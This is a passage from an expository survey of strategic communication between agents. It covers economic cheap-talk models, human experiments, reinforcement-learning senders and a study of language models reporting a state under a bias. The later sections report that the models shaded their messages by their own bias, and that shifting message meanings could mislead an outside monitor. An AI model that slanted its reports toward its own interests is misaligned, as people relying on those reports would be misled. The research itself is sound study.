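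Who decides often makes little difference to the agents' combined expected loss. With λ = 0.75 and δ = 0.25, the loss is 0.182 if the agents decide and 0.185 if the central agent does. With the same λ and δ = 4, the central agent does slightly better, with a loss of 0.345 compared with 0.349. If the central agent knew both states, the loss would fall to 0.167 in the first case and 0.314 in the second, so choosing the better arrangement removes only a small part of the loss caused by private information. The choice matters more when the agents are more selfish. With λ = 1 and δ = 1, the loss is about 9% higher if the agents decide than if the central agent does.

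Lowering λ helps under either arrangement. If a company could set it freely, it would choose 1/2, and who decides would no longer matter. Alonso and colleagues assume that companies can't do this because managers also need a reason to work hard for their own divisions. Their evidence from real companies is informal. Before 1918, managers at General Motors received a fixed share of their own division's profits. The company later introduced a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the whole company, and committees where divisions exchanged information. Its long-time president, Alfred Sloan, thought the bonus plan had done almost as much as the coordination system to make decentralization work.

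The order of decisions also matters. Suppose agent 2 sends a message, agent 1 books its delivery, and agent 2 sees that booking before making its own. Agent 1 can then book whatever suits it and leave agent 2 to adjust, so agent 2 has more reason to exaggerate in its message. If the two states are equally variable, letting a central agent decide works better than decentralizing at any λ above 1/2 once δ is high enough. For any given δ, decentralizing still works better if λ is close enough to 1/2.

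### Agents with unequal needs

The two shops in the example are alike, but one agent may depend on coordination far more than the other. Rantakari (2008), in *Governing Adaptation*, independently developed a similar model in which the divisions can differ in size, in how variable their conditions are, and in how much each loses when their actions differ. In his main analysis, each manager cares only about their own division.

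He adds two unequal ways of dividing the decisions: headquarters controls one division while the other runs itself, or one division's manager controls both. One of these does best when the divisions differ enough. If one division needs coordination more but both have a similar need to suit their own conditions, the division that needs more coordination should run itself and headquarters should control the other. If one division needs coordination much more and also has less need to suit its own conditions, the other division should run itself, and either its manager or headquarters should control the more dependent one.

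If one manager makes both decisions, it is better to choose the one who cares less about coordination and whose local conditions matter more. Either manager would coordinate the decisions, because a gap between them hurts that manager's own division. But either would also neglect the other division's local conditions, so it is better if the neglected conditions are the ones that matter less.

Rantakari's results for equal divisions agree with those of Alonso and colleagues. The two standard arrangements perform almost equally well when coordination hardly matters and when it matters overwhelmingly. If the managers' goals are close enough, decentralized decision-making always performs better.

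### Choosing one of two options

Agents that prefer different delivery times can agree on one in between, but many coordination problems allow no compromise, for example when two agents must each adopt one of two file formats. In *Pre-Communication in a Coordination Game with Incomplete Information*, Li, Yang and Zhang study this case and find that peers can reveal more to each other than to a central agent.

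In their model, agent 1 is known to favour option A and agent 2 to favour option B. The strength of each preference is private and ranges from 0 to 1. An agent that picks its favourite gains an amount equal to the strength of its preference, but if the two picks differ, each agent loses an amount c. Before picking, each agent reports how strong its preference is. If the reports differ, both agents pick the favourite of the one that reported the stronger preference. If the reports are the same, each agent decides alone whether to pick its own favourite or the other's.

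That last case keeps the reports informative. Suppose c = 1 and there are two messages, "mild" and "strong". In equilibrium, agents with a preference below about 0.31 say "mild". Two agents that both say "strong" end up with different options 62% of the time. An agent with a preference of only 0.1 would get its way more often by saying "strong", but it would also risk more mismatches. Its expected payoff is −0.135 from "mild" and −0.145 from "strong", so it says "mild". With more messages the agents can reveal more, and the most informative equilibrium again has infinitely many intervals, which are shortest for the weakest preferences.

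A central agent that tries to maximize the combined payoff imposes a mismatch only when both agents seem keen enough on their favourites to make it worthwhile. This removes the risk of a wasteful mismatch, and without that risk vertical reports lose most of their information and can distinguish at most two levels of preference. When c is above about 0.317, the central agent learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues show that reports can stay informative if the central agent can commit beforehand to allowing some mismatches, so the problem is its freedom to do what seems best after reading them.

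The more informative arrangement isn't always better. When c is between about 0.32 and 0.48, the agents do better deciding for themselves. Above 0.48, they do better under a central agent that has learned nothing and picks at random, because it at least prevents mismatches.

Even between peers, this information may be lost if the agents can keep talking. Li and colleagues point out that if the agents settled every tie with a shared coin toss, all of them would claim the strongest possible preference, and their messages would carry no information. Heller and Kuzmics (2021) turn a similar idea into a general test in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if, after the agents have exchanged messages, talking further would not let them switch to another equilibrium that is better for both.

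In Heller and Kuzmics's basic model, each agent privately knows which option it prefers and how strongly. An agent of type u, between 0 and 1, gets u if both choose "right", 1 − u if both choose "left", and nothing if they choose differently. Heller and Kuzmics prove that an equilibrium passes their test exactly when the agents never mismatch, choose the option they both prefer if there is one, and reveal only which option they prefer. If one agent has u = 0.9 and the other 0.4, they learn that they disagree, but not that the first has a much stronger preference. They may well settle on "left", which gives a combined payoff of 0.7, although "right" would have given 1.3.

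The outcome is still far better than a mismatch, and it needs very little communication. Heller and Kuzmics cite a 1997 series of US radio-frequency auctions in which companies avoided competing by using the last digits of their bids to signal which regions they wanted. How much agents reveal about the *strength* of their preferences thus depends on whether a failed exchange ends the conversation. Software agents that can easily send another message seem closer to Heller and Kuzmics's assumption, though agents with a limited number of turns may not be.

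### Tests with people

In *Communication and behavior in organizations*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019) tested the model with continuous actions on 238 students in Mexico City. Each student played 15 paid rounds with randomly chosen partners. In some groups, two players exchanged messages and made their own decisions, while in others they reported to a third player who decided for both and earned the average of their payoffs. The two players earned money only from their own results, so λ was 1, and δ was either 1/3 or 3. The researchers also paid players for accurate guesses about the states they hadn't seen, to measure what each reader had learned.

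The table shows the average squared error of those guesses as a share of the state's variance, next to the value the theory predicts for the most informative equilibrium.

| Reports | Need for coordination, δ | Predicted | Observed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1/3 | 21% | 43% | 6 points |
| Horizontal | 3 | 16% | 22% | 8 points |
| Vertical | 1/3 | 6% | 18% | 8 points |
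| Vertical | 3 | 12.5% | 40% | 21 points |

Two of the predictions hold up. Horizontal reports improved as coordination became more important, and vertical reports were more informative than horizontal ones when coordination was less important. Vertical reports appeared to get worse as δ rose, as predicted, but the result for δ = 3 is too imprecise to rule out chance. The observed errors exceed the predicted ones in every row, although the difference is statistically clear only for horizontal reports at δ = 1/3. Some of the excess may come from readers misunderstanding the messages, because a bad guess raises the observed error even when the message was informative.

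Evdokimov and Garfagnini attribute 94% of the players' losses above the theoretical optimum to poor decisions and only 6% to poor communication. At δ = 1/3, players who decided for themselves gave their own state a weight of 0.49 instead of the optimal 0.75, so they moved too far towards their partners. Central players put too much weight on what suited each player individually, 0.95 instead of 0.71, and did too little to bring the two actions together. These errors disappeared on average in further sessions at δ = 3, where everyone saw both states.

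Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, found that free conversation changes what people reveal to a manager. In their game, two agents know which situation they are in but want different outcomes, and a manager who doesn't know the situation chooses for both. In the only equilibrium without random choices, the manager learns nothing. When the agents had to choose from fixed messages, they often lied, and the groups earned no more than they could have without any information. When all three could chat freely, the agents almost never lied, and the groups achieved about half of the possible gains.

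The researchers then added some features of chat to the fixed messages, but this affected lying less than half as much as free chat did. They don't know why free chat works so well. They suggest that theories like that of Alonso and colleagues may exaggerate how much agents distort their reports to a centre, and so undervalue centralization. But the comparison is loose, because the researchers' game has a different structure and the same people played it together repeatedly, which gave them reasons to be honest that a single round wouldn't.

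### From managers to AI agents

None of these experiments used AI agents, so applying them to AI agents means inferring from theory and human behaviour. The nearest equivalent of a headquarters is an orchestrator, an agent that collects reports from other agents and tells them what to do. If the model of Alonso and colleagues carries over, agents scored partly on their own results should give more precise reports to an orchestrator that gives everyone's results equal weight than to each other. The difference in precision should be smallest when the agents' outputs have to match closely. When the agents must all adopt one of two options, the orchestrator may learn less from them than they would learn from each other.

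Two of the model's assumptions may fit AI agents less well than they fit managers. A developer can set the weights in each agent's score directly and might choose a λ closer to 1/2 than a company could, although an agent's actual goals may differ from its score. A developer can also fix an orchestrator's decision rule in code before any reports arrive, whereas the headquarters in these models always does what looks best after reading them.

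## Agents that learn to communicate by trial and error

The equilibrium models assume that agents know each other's goals and can work out what a message implies. Many software agents don't know these goals or reason about messages this way. They learn by *reinforcement*, trying actions, receiving numerical rewards, and repeating whatever earned more. Nobody tells the sender what its messages mean or the receiver how to read them, so any meaning has to come from the rewards.

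An agent that learns alone in a stable environment can be guaranteed to find its best behaviour, given enough time, but two agents that learn together have no such guarantee. Garrido-Merchán explains that a learner can treat other agents as part of its environment only while their behaviour stays fixed. If the forecasting agent is changing its reports while the purchasing agent is changing its orders, each is adapting to behaviour that the other may already have changed. They might reach one of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, get stuck in babbling, or never settle at all.

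### Early experiments with neural networks

The first results for agents with separate goals were discouraging. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had a private value for each kind of item. The agents took turns proposing a division and sending a string of arbitrary symbols, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. In the cheap-talk version, the agents couldn't see each other's proposals, so each had to decide whether to accept from the symbols alone.

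In some pairs, each agent earned the sum of both agents' rewards (λ = 1/2 in the previous section's terms), while in others each earned only its own (λ = 1). Pairs that shared rewards achieved 99% of the highest possible joint reward with cheap talk and 95% without it. Pairs that didn't share rewards achieved 75% with cheap talk and 77% without it, a negligible difference given how much the results varied between games.

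The researchers also trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from their messages. Without the messages, guesses were right 20% of the time. For pairs that shared rewards, the classifier's accuracy was 81% for the agent that moved second and 26% for the one that moved first, so one agent had become the speaker and the other the listener. For selfish pairs, accuracy was only 25% and 21%, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge.

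Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) dispute that conclusion in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. They argue that the selfish agents had learned to communicate ineffectively, and that communication emerges only if both agents can benefit from it. Because proposals were hidden, a selfish agent had an incentive to claim all the items whatever message it sent, as Cao and colleagues' agents did. The other agent therefore had little reason to read the messages. After a small change to the game, selfish agents learned to communicate.

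Noukhovitch and colleagues also built a game in which they could vary how much the agents' goals conflict. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver, whose target is a fixed angle (the bias) away from the sender's, then picks a point without seeing either target. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. At a bias of 0° the agents have the same target, and at 180° any point closer to one agent's target is farther from the other's.

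If the symbols convey nothing, each agent misses by 90° on average. The receiver has no other source of information, so a smaller loss shows both that the message was informative and that the receiver used it. This avoids the problem that Lowe and colleagues found. The researchers tested seven biases, 30° apart, and searched for the training settings that gave the lowest combined loss for each bias. Agents communicated at biases up to 90° but conveyed almost nothing at 120° or more.

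Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that communication is proportional to cooperation, because the agents' combined loss rose in proportion to the bias, which is the angle between their targets. But the combined loss would rise in the same way if the messages stayed perfectly informative, since even a receiver that knew both targets exactly could not get it below that angle. The breakdown at 120° is more convincing evidence, because the agents could have reached a combined loss of 120° but ended up near 180°. The researchers selected the best training settings for each bias, so the results show what agents can learn more than what they usually learn.

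### One learning step

Nobody has worked out the equilibria of the circular game, so we can't tell from its results whether the agents communicated as much as theory allows. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) therefore returned to Crawford and Sobel's original game and replaced the neural networks with two tables of numbers. The state is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender has six initially meaningless messages, and the receiver has eleven actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Payoffs are the negative of the squared losses in the standard version.

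The sender's table has a row for each state and a column for each message. Each entry is an estimate of the payoff from sending that message in that state. The receiver's table has a row for each message and a column for each action.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the state is 0.4. The sender sends message 3, and the receiver responds with 0.6. The best action for the sender is 0.5, so its payoff is −0.01. If its estimate for message 3 in state 0.4 was −0.05, it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the new payoff, to −0.046. The best action for the receiver is 0.4, so its payoff is −0.04. If its estimate for action 0.6 after message 3 was −0.02, that estimate falls to −0.022. All other estimates stay the same. The sender is now slightly more likely to send message 3 in state 0.4, and the receiver is slightly less likely to respond to it with 0.6.

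The agents pick each option with a probability proportional to e^(estimate/τ), where τ is the *temperature*. They don't always pick the option with the highest estimate, because they might then never discover a better one. At the starting temperature of 0.1, an option with an estimate of −0.01 is about 1.5 times as likely to be picked as one with −0.05. At a temperature of 0.01, it is about 55 times as likely. Condorelli and Furlan lower the temperature slightly after every round, so the agents experiment widely at first and hardly at all by the end. A run stops once both agents' behaviour has stayed almost constant for 10,000 rounds, or after ten million rounds at most.

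### When both sides learn

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels between 0 and 0.5. The agents nearly always settled on an equilibrium in which the sender groups neighbouring states together, although neither was given the concept of equilibrium.

In equilibrium, a sender in any state must do at least as well with its own group's message as with a neighbouring group's. Applying this condition to this grid gives the next table, which shows the most informative equilibrium for each range of biases.

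| Bias | States that share a message | Normalized mutual information | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0 / 0.2, 0.4 / 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0, 0.2 / 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.36 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 / 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | All six | 0 | 0.117 |

The learned messages became less informative as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the best equilibrium or the second best, which becomes the best at a somewhat higher bias. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that agents drop to the second best when the sender is nearly indifferent between two messages. At a bias of 0.14, for example, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.14. In the three-group equilibrium, its own message leads to an action of 0, for a payoff of −0.020, and the next message up leads to 0.3, for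 a payoff of −0.026. The sender can easily miss such a small difference while both agents are still experimenting.

At biases below 0.1, the agents fell further short of what theory allows. Full revelation is an equilibrium up to 0.1, but they learned it only when the bias was almost zero. Once the bias reached about 0.05, they settled on the equilibrium that is the most informative one possible just above 0.1. Predicting the most informative equilibrium would therefore be roughly right at middling biases but too optimistic at small ones. Agents that experimented for longer came closer to that equilibrium.

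The main results held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the learning rate, the number of states and the shape of the loss function. With only three messages, the agents tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. But when low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better than under babbling. A receiver that learns from its own rewards therefore isn't always safe from manipulation. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this result, but they suspect it occurs because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions.

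### When the receiver keeps up

Calvano and colleagues studied a sender that learns in much the same way but faces a better-informed receiver. In every round, the receiver knows how the sender currently uses its messages and picks the average state given the message it reads. It doesn't try to influence what the sender learns. The researchers compare the receiver to a host on a rental platform such as Airbnb who gets price suggestions from an algorithm. The algorithm changes slowly enough for a host to learn how its suggestions work, but each host is only one of many users and can't expect to retrain it. The simulations used 21 states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and 21 messages. About one message in 1,000 remained random because the sender never stopped experimenting completely.

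When the two agents have the same goal, babbling doesn't last. If the sender happens to send message 7 slightly more often in state 0.9 than in other states, the receiver's response to that message rises a little above 0.5. The sender then gets a higher reward for message 7 in state 0.9 and a lower one in low states, so it sends the message more often in state 0.9 and less often in low states. This raises the receiver's response further.

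Calvano and colleagues prove that any outcome this process settles on removes at least 98% of the babbling loss on their grid. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, the agents removed between 98% and 99.5% of that loss. No run ended in full revelation, even when it started there. Early in a run, the sender experiments so much that the receiver discounts its messages and keeps its responses closer to 0.5. A sender in an extreme state then gains by exaggerating, and groups of states near the two ends start to share messages.

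Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is stable on this grid once the sender's bias exceeds 0.025, so play never settles. At a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has three groups, containing 1, 7 and 13 states. If the sender uses one message for each group, it sends the other 18 only when experimenting at random. These experiments are equally likely in every state, so the receiver responds to them with 0.5. A sender in state 0.40 wants exactly that response, but its own group's message gets it 0.7. It eventually discovers that the unused messages do better and abandons the equilibrium. Using several messages for each group doesn't help, because small random differences between them grow, as they do under babbling.

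Instead, the agents' behavior cycles. The highest states share one or more messages permanently, while the sender keeps changing its messages for the states below them. The following example uses a bias of 0.1 and starts with each lower state having its own message.

1. In state 0 the sender wants 0.10. Through experimenting, it learns that the message for state 0.10 gets it exactly that, and it begins to send that message.
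2. The receiver now gets the same message in states 0 and 0.10, so it lowers its response to 0.05. That is too low for a sender in state 0.10, which wants 0.20 and moves to a message from further up the scale. Senders in other low states do the same.
3. The message that originally meant 0 has fallen out of use. It now occurs only in random experiments, so the receiver responds to it with 0.5.
4. In state 0.40 the sender wants 0.5, but lower states have been copying its message and have pulled the response below 0.40. It switches to the abandoned message. Once the receiver notices, it responds with 0.40, which is still better for the sender than sharing a message with the lower states.
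5. Senders in lower states start to copy the new message for 0.40, another message falls out of use at the bottom, and the process repeats.

Calvano and colleagues call this an "escalator". The sender always tries to exaggerate, but at any moment only a few states share a message, and the receiver has learned which ones. The messages therefore stay highly informative even though their meanings keep changing.

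Both agents did better on average than in the best equilibrium at both biases tested, 0.1 and 0.2. At a bias of 0.1, the receiver's loss on this grid is 0.092 under babbling and 0.025 in the best equilibrium, and it fell below 0.025 with the cycling messages. A platform could therefore gain by leaving its recommendations to a learning algorithm, even if it could calculate the best equilibrium.

The best amount of experimentation depends on the sender's bias. When the agents shared goals, reducing experimentation very slowly nearly always led the sender to reveal all its information. When the sender was biased, slowing the reduction past some point lowered the sender's own payoff. A developer who doesn't know whether the agents' goals diverge can't choose a schedule that is best in both cases.

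### Why one pair settles and the other cycles

The two studies use almost the same learning rule for the sender, so the difference probably comes from the receiver and from how long the agents keep experimenting. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learns its response to each message separately. If the sender rarely uses a message, the receiver's response to it depends on a few old experiments. When Condorelli and Furlan gave the sender spare messages, the receiver learned to answer them in ways that gave the sender no reason to use them. The receiver in the other study always answers an unused message with 0.5, which is the response a sender somewhat below the middle wants. Condorelli and Furlan's agents also stop experimenting, so late in a run they would be unlikely to discover a profitable change even if one existed.

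Two learning agents don't always settle into stable behaviour, however. Noukhovitch and colleagues' agents generally kept changing theirs until the end of training, although their losses levelled off. The game's states lie on a circle, so there is no highest state and a sender can keep shifting its messages in the same direction indefinitely.

The studies also measure different things. Condorelli and Furlan report the behaviour a pair settles on. Calvano and colleagues record the sender's behaviour when each run is stopped, wherever the sender is in its cycle, and average the payoffs over 1,000 runs. Payoffs above those of every equilibrium don't contradict the theory, because its limits apply only in equilibrium and the cycling sender never reaches one.

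How fast the receiver adapts also matters. Calvano and colleagues show that their theoretical results also hold for a receiver that learns gradually, provided it adapts faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would learn less, because the sender would keep adjusting to outdated responses, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. Condorelli and Furlan's agents, which learn at equal rates, convey less than the cycling sender. This fits the conjecture, but the grids and the amount of experimentation also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning speed.

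A purchasing agent that always orders what the forecasting agent requests can lose less than it would in equilibrium, so a receiver that never adapts isn't necessarily the worst case. If the conjecture is right, the danger is correcting too late.

### From simulations to deployed agents

Condorelli and Furlan's study is closest to a case where a developer trains two agents together and then fixes their behaviour before deploying them. If the sender is moderately biased, the developer should expect it to report in a few broad categories. The resemblance is loose, though, because the study's agents faced six states and had up to ten million rounds to learn, while agents that handle varied tasks rarely meet exactly the same decision twice.

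A pair's code may also be useless to other agents. In another of Cao and colleagues' experiments, one agent trained with several partners that all shared its rewards, but the partners used the symbols in almost unrelated ways, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.27. Agents built on language models start with a shared language, and most have never been trained in a game like this. Calvano and colleagues gave each message a natural meaning, either by slightly penalizing the sender for departing from it or by having some receivers take messages literally. The learning process was much the same, and the sender learned to use the natural meanings.

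Their own study applies to a sender that keeps learning while in use, as a pricing or recommendation system might. To get the same benefit, the shop's purchasing agent would have to re-estimate what the forecasting agent's figures mean more often than the forecasting agent changes their meaning. To do that, it would need to find out the true demand soon after each order, which isn't always possible. If the shop sells out, for example, it can't tell how much more it could have sold.

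The cycle could also mislead anyone monitoring the agents from outside. If the owner collected a year of reports and looked for one fixed meaning for each message, they would find the same message sent in many states. The reports would look nearly uninformative, even if the purchasing agent had read each one correctly at the time.

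## Language models and people as biased advisers

A researcher can test a language model without training rounds by describing Crawford and Sobel's game in a few sentences, telling the model the state and its own bias, and reading what it writes. Economists had already run this kind of test on people and found that when senders' goals differ widely from the receiver's, they reveal more than they would in any equilibrium of the game.

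### The human baseline

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested a simplified version of the game on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The sender saw it and sent one of these numbers, or named several and let the computer pick one at random to send. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Each player got 110 points minus 10 × (distance between the receiver's choice and that player's preferred action)^1.4, with preferred actions defined as in the standard version. Nobody met the same partner twice, so senders had no reputation to protect.

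The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what the students did. In the last three columns, the predicted value comes first and the observed value second.

| Bias | States that share a message in equilibrium | Correlation of states and messages | Correlation of states and actions | Receiver's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 1, 3 / 5, 7, 9 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
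| 2 | 1 / 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | All five | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

As the theory predicts, less information got through as the bias rose. But at a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, the messages still depended on the state. Sending more information than the most informative equilibrium allows is *over-revelation*, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication.

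The evidence that senders reveal more than predicted is weaker at biases of 1.2 and 2 than the table suggests. The predicted correlations rest on the assumption that a sender who groups states 1 and 3 sends either number at random. If that sender always sent "1" for this group and "7" for the other, the predicted correlation at a bias of 1.2 would be 0.87 instead of 0.75. With one fixed message per group at a bias of 2, it would be 0.71 instead of 0.50. Both are close to what Cai and Wang observed. At a bias of 4 the prediction is zero whichever messages the sender uses, so the excess there is real.

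The messages were informative, but the receivers didn't benefit because many didn't know how to interpret them. At a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 points, but the students averaged 65.8. When the message was "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%. Across all the states in which senders sent this message, choosing 5 earned about 70 points on average, whereas choosing 3 would have earned about 80.

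Practice didn't help either. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds, even though both players learned the true state after each one. Giving the sender only a noisy signal of the state made no noticeable difference.

### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

People might over-reveal because they dislike lying or care about the other player. Or they might be trying to earn as much as they can but misjudge how others will behave.

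Cai and Wang develop the second explanation by sorting players into levels of reasoning. At the first level, senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. At the next level, a sender expects to be believed, so it states the action it wants, which is the state plus the bias. A receiver who expects this subtracts the bias. A sender who expects the subtraction adds more, and so on. About 75% of the students fitted one of these types. At a bias of 4, the two most common states behind the message "5" were 5, where a truthful sender sends it, and 1, where a sender who adds the bias sends it. Cai and Wang also found that a different model, in which players have correct beliefs but choose imperfectly, fitted well.

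To separate the explanations, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, gave 240 students in Hong Kong several tasks. In one of them, the sender sees whether a colour is blue or green and can send "Blue", "Green" or "either Blue or Green". The receiver picks X, Y or Z, with these payoffs:

| Colour | X: sender, receiver | Y: sender, receiver | Z: sender, receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
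| Blue | 80, 80 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |
| Green | 30, 10 | 10, 80 | 50, 50 |

If the receiver knew the colour, it would choose X for blue and Y for green. A sender who sees green wants to avoid Y, so it wants the receiver to believe the colour is blue. In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver learns nothing from the messages and always chooses Z, for a payoff of 50. In the main version of the experiment, receivers averaged 57.6.

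Senders who saw blue nearly always said so. Of those who saw green, 43% said "Blue", 53% said "either", and 4% said "Green". "Either" was vague but true, and 92% of the time it came from a sender who had seen green. A receiver who understood this could have earned about 74 points by answering "either" with Y, but receivers most often answered Z.

In this version the students played in teams of two. Before choosing, each student wrote down what they expected the other side to do and tried to persuade their teammate, so Lafky and colleagues could compare the students' choices with their beliefs. The vast majority of senders chose the message that would earn them the most given their beliefs. For example, a sender who saw green and expected the receiver to take every message literally would earn 50 from "either", 30 from "Blue" and 10 from "Green".

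The researchers also had each student roll two dice and report the lower number, with higher reports earning more money. Honesty in this task was a poor predictor of whether the same person told the truth in the colour game. Senders behaved much the same whether or not the round counted towards the receiver's pay, so generosity doesn't explain the result. Lafky and colleagues conclude that over-revelation comes mainly from how people reason about each other. Their evidence is strongest for vague messages and lies. A sender who sees blue has the same interests as the receiver, so a truthful "Blue" doesn't show whether the sender cares about honesty.

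True messages can also be strategic. Lafky and colleagues cite an experiment by Sutter in which many senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it.

### Eight language models as senders

Developers train language models to be honest as well as helpful, and this training might work like a dislike of lying. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore expected models to reveal more than the equilibrium allows. In a preprint, they report testing eight models in the standard version of the game. The plan they fixed before collecting data included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, which are reasoning models that work through a problem before answering.

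In each prompt, the researchers gave the model a state to six decimal places, its bias and its payoff rule, and asked for one short message. They used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and tested the same 200 states at each bias with three versions of the prompt. One was neutral. In another, they told the model to maximize its own payoff, and in the third, they told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Including some later variations, they collected 39,569 messages. Llama broke the required format in 16% of its messages, so they left it out of the averages.

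The researchers used a statistical decoder in place of a receiver. They fitted a separate decoder for each combination of model, bias and prompt to predict the state from the message, and they took its prediction as the receiver's action.

| Bias | Normalized mutual information, equilibrium | Normalized mutual information, models | Sender's loss, equilibrium | Sender's loss, models (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
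| 0 | 1 | 0.996 | 0 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The models' messages became only slightly less informative as the bias rose. At the largest bias, they carried about 4.5 times as much information as messages in the most informative equilibrium. The receiver's errors were also small. The median sender loss was 0.0163, of which the squared bias accounts for 0.0144. That leaves a receiver loss of about 0.002, compared with 0.0352 in equilibrium.

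With no bias, the models reported the exact state. With a bias, they typically added the bias to the state, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 would write "0.52". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias.

This habit is one step above truth-telling on Cai and Wang's ladder. It preserved more information in the models' messages than in the students' for at least two reasons. First, the students used a mixture of habits, so the same number could mean different things, while the decoder had to learn only one model's habit at a time. Second, the students couldn't send a number above 9. At a bias of 4, a student who added the bias would have to send "9" in states 5, 7 and 9. The models' prompts set no upper limit.

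The researchers also fitted the decoder separately at each bias level, so it never had to estimate the bias. In practice a receiver may not know the bias, but that alone wouldn't make such reports useless. If the receiver knew only that the sender had added one of the study's five biases, each equally likely, it could subtract their average, 0.05, and lose only about 0.002. It would lose much more if it didn't know the sender's habit of adding a bias.

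Hasani Balyani and colleagues report that telling the models to maximize their payoff, rather than to be honest, had a negligible effect. They give no figures for this comparison, but the 99.5% result supports their claim. That result covers all three prompts, so if the honesty prompt had made models report the plain state, about a third of the messages would have failed to match.

### Hints about the equilibrium

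The models never used intervals on their own. To find out whether they could, Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran the game again and told the models, as a hint, that the equilibrium divides the states into intervals and how many there are. The models still had to work out where the intervals began and ended.

The reasoning models often named the correct equilibrium interval. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 27% to 64%, and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 45%. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models are also newer, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself made the difference.

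A model could have reproduced the formula for the intervals from its training data, or produced as many intervals as the prompt specified. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a hint that gave two intervals more than any equilibrium can have. At a bias of 0.12, for example, the prompt specified four intervals, although at most two are possible.

Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the wrong number in the hint and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 instead sent labels such as "Interval 9" that fitted the number in the hint. Its earlier success might therefore reflect a real calculation or just a tendency to produce as many intervals as the prompt named. Gemini could also have used a remembered formula to find the true intervals. The data from this test are incomplete for some models, with only 89 of the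 planned 200 messages from GPT-5.5 at the largest bias.

The correct hint raised the senders' losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, and made their messages less informative in 30. A sender choosing the best message for this decoder would have kept stating numbers rather than intervals. The models may have treated the hint as an instruction. If so, their use of intervals is weak evidence of what they would do when pursuing their own goals.

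### A decoder that hid the intervals

Hasani Balyani and colleagues almost missed these results because of an error in their analysis. Their original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from it to the state. That worked when nearly every message was just a number. With the hint, some messages named an interval by its position and others gave its endpoints. The decoder extracted 7 from "Interval 7" and 0.51 from "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and treated both as values on the same scale.

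At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages. Yet the original analysis found only two groups of states and a normalized mutual information of 0.17, so GPT-5.5, one of the most capable models, appeared to be among the least informative.

The researchers found the problem by checking the messages without a fitted decoder. They searched each message for a stated interval, then checked whether it matched an equilibrium interval to within 0.005 and contained the true state. They then built a new decoder that used the midpoint of a stated interval and handled numbers and labels separately. For the same GPT-5.5 messages, it gave a normalized mutual information of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529, and found six groups.

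The method for counting groups was also flawed, because it penalized each extra group so heavily that, with states between 0 and 1, it could never find more than two. Setting the analysis plan in advance prevented neither mistake, and the researchers describe the original result as "confident, publishable, and false". They now recommend that any study that relies on a learned decoder also measure the messages without one.

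### Were the models honest?

The models revealed nearly all their information, but whenever they had a bias, their reports were false as statements about the state. A bare "0.52" could also be a request for an action of 0.52, which would accurately express the sender's preferred action. The prompts didn't specify which meaning the number should have.

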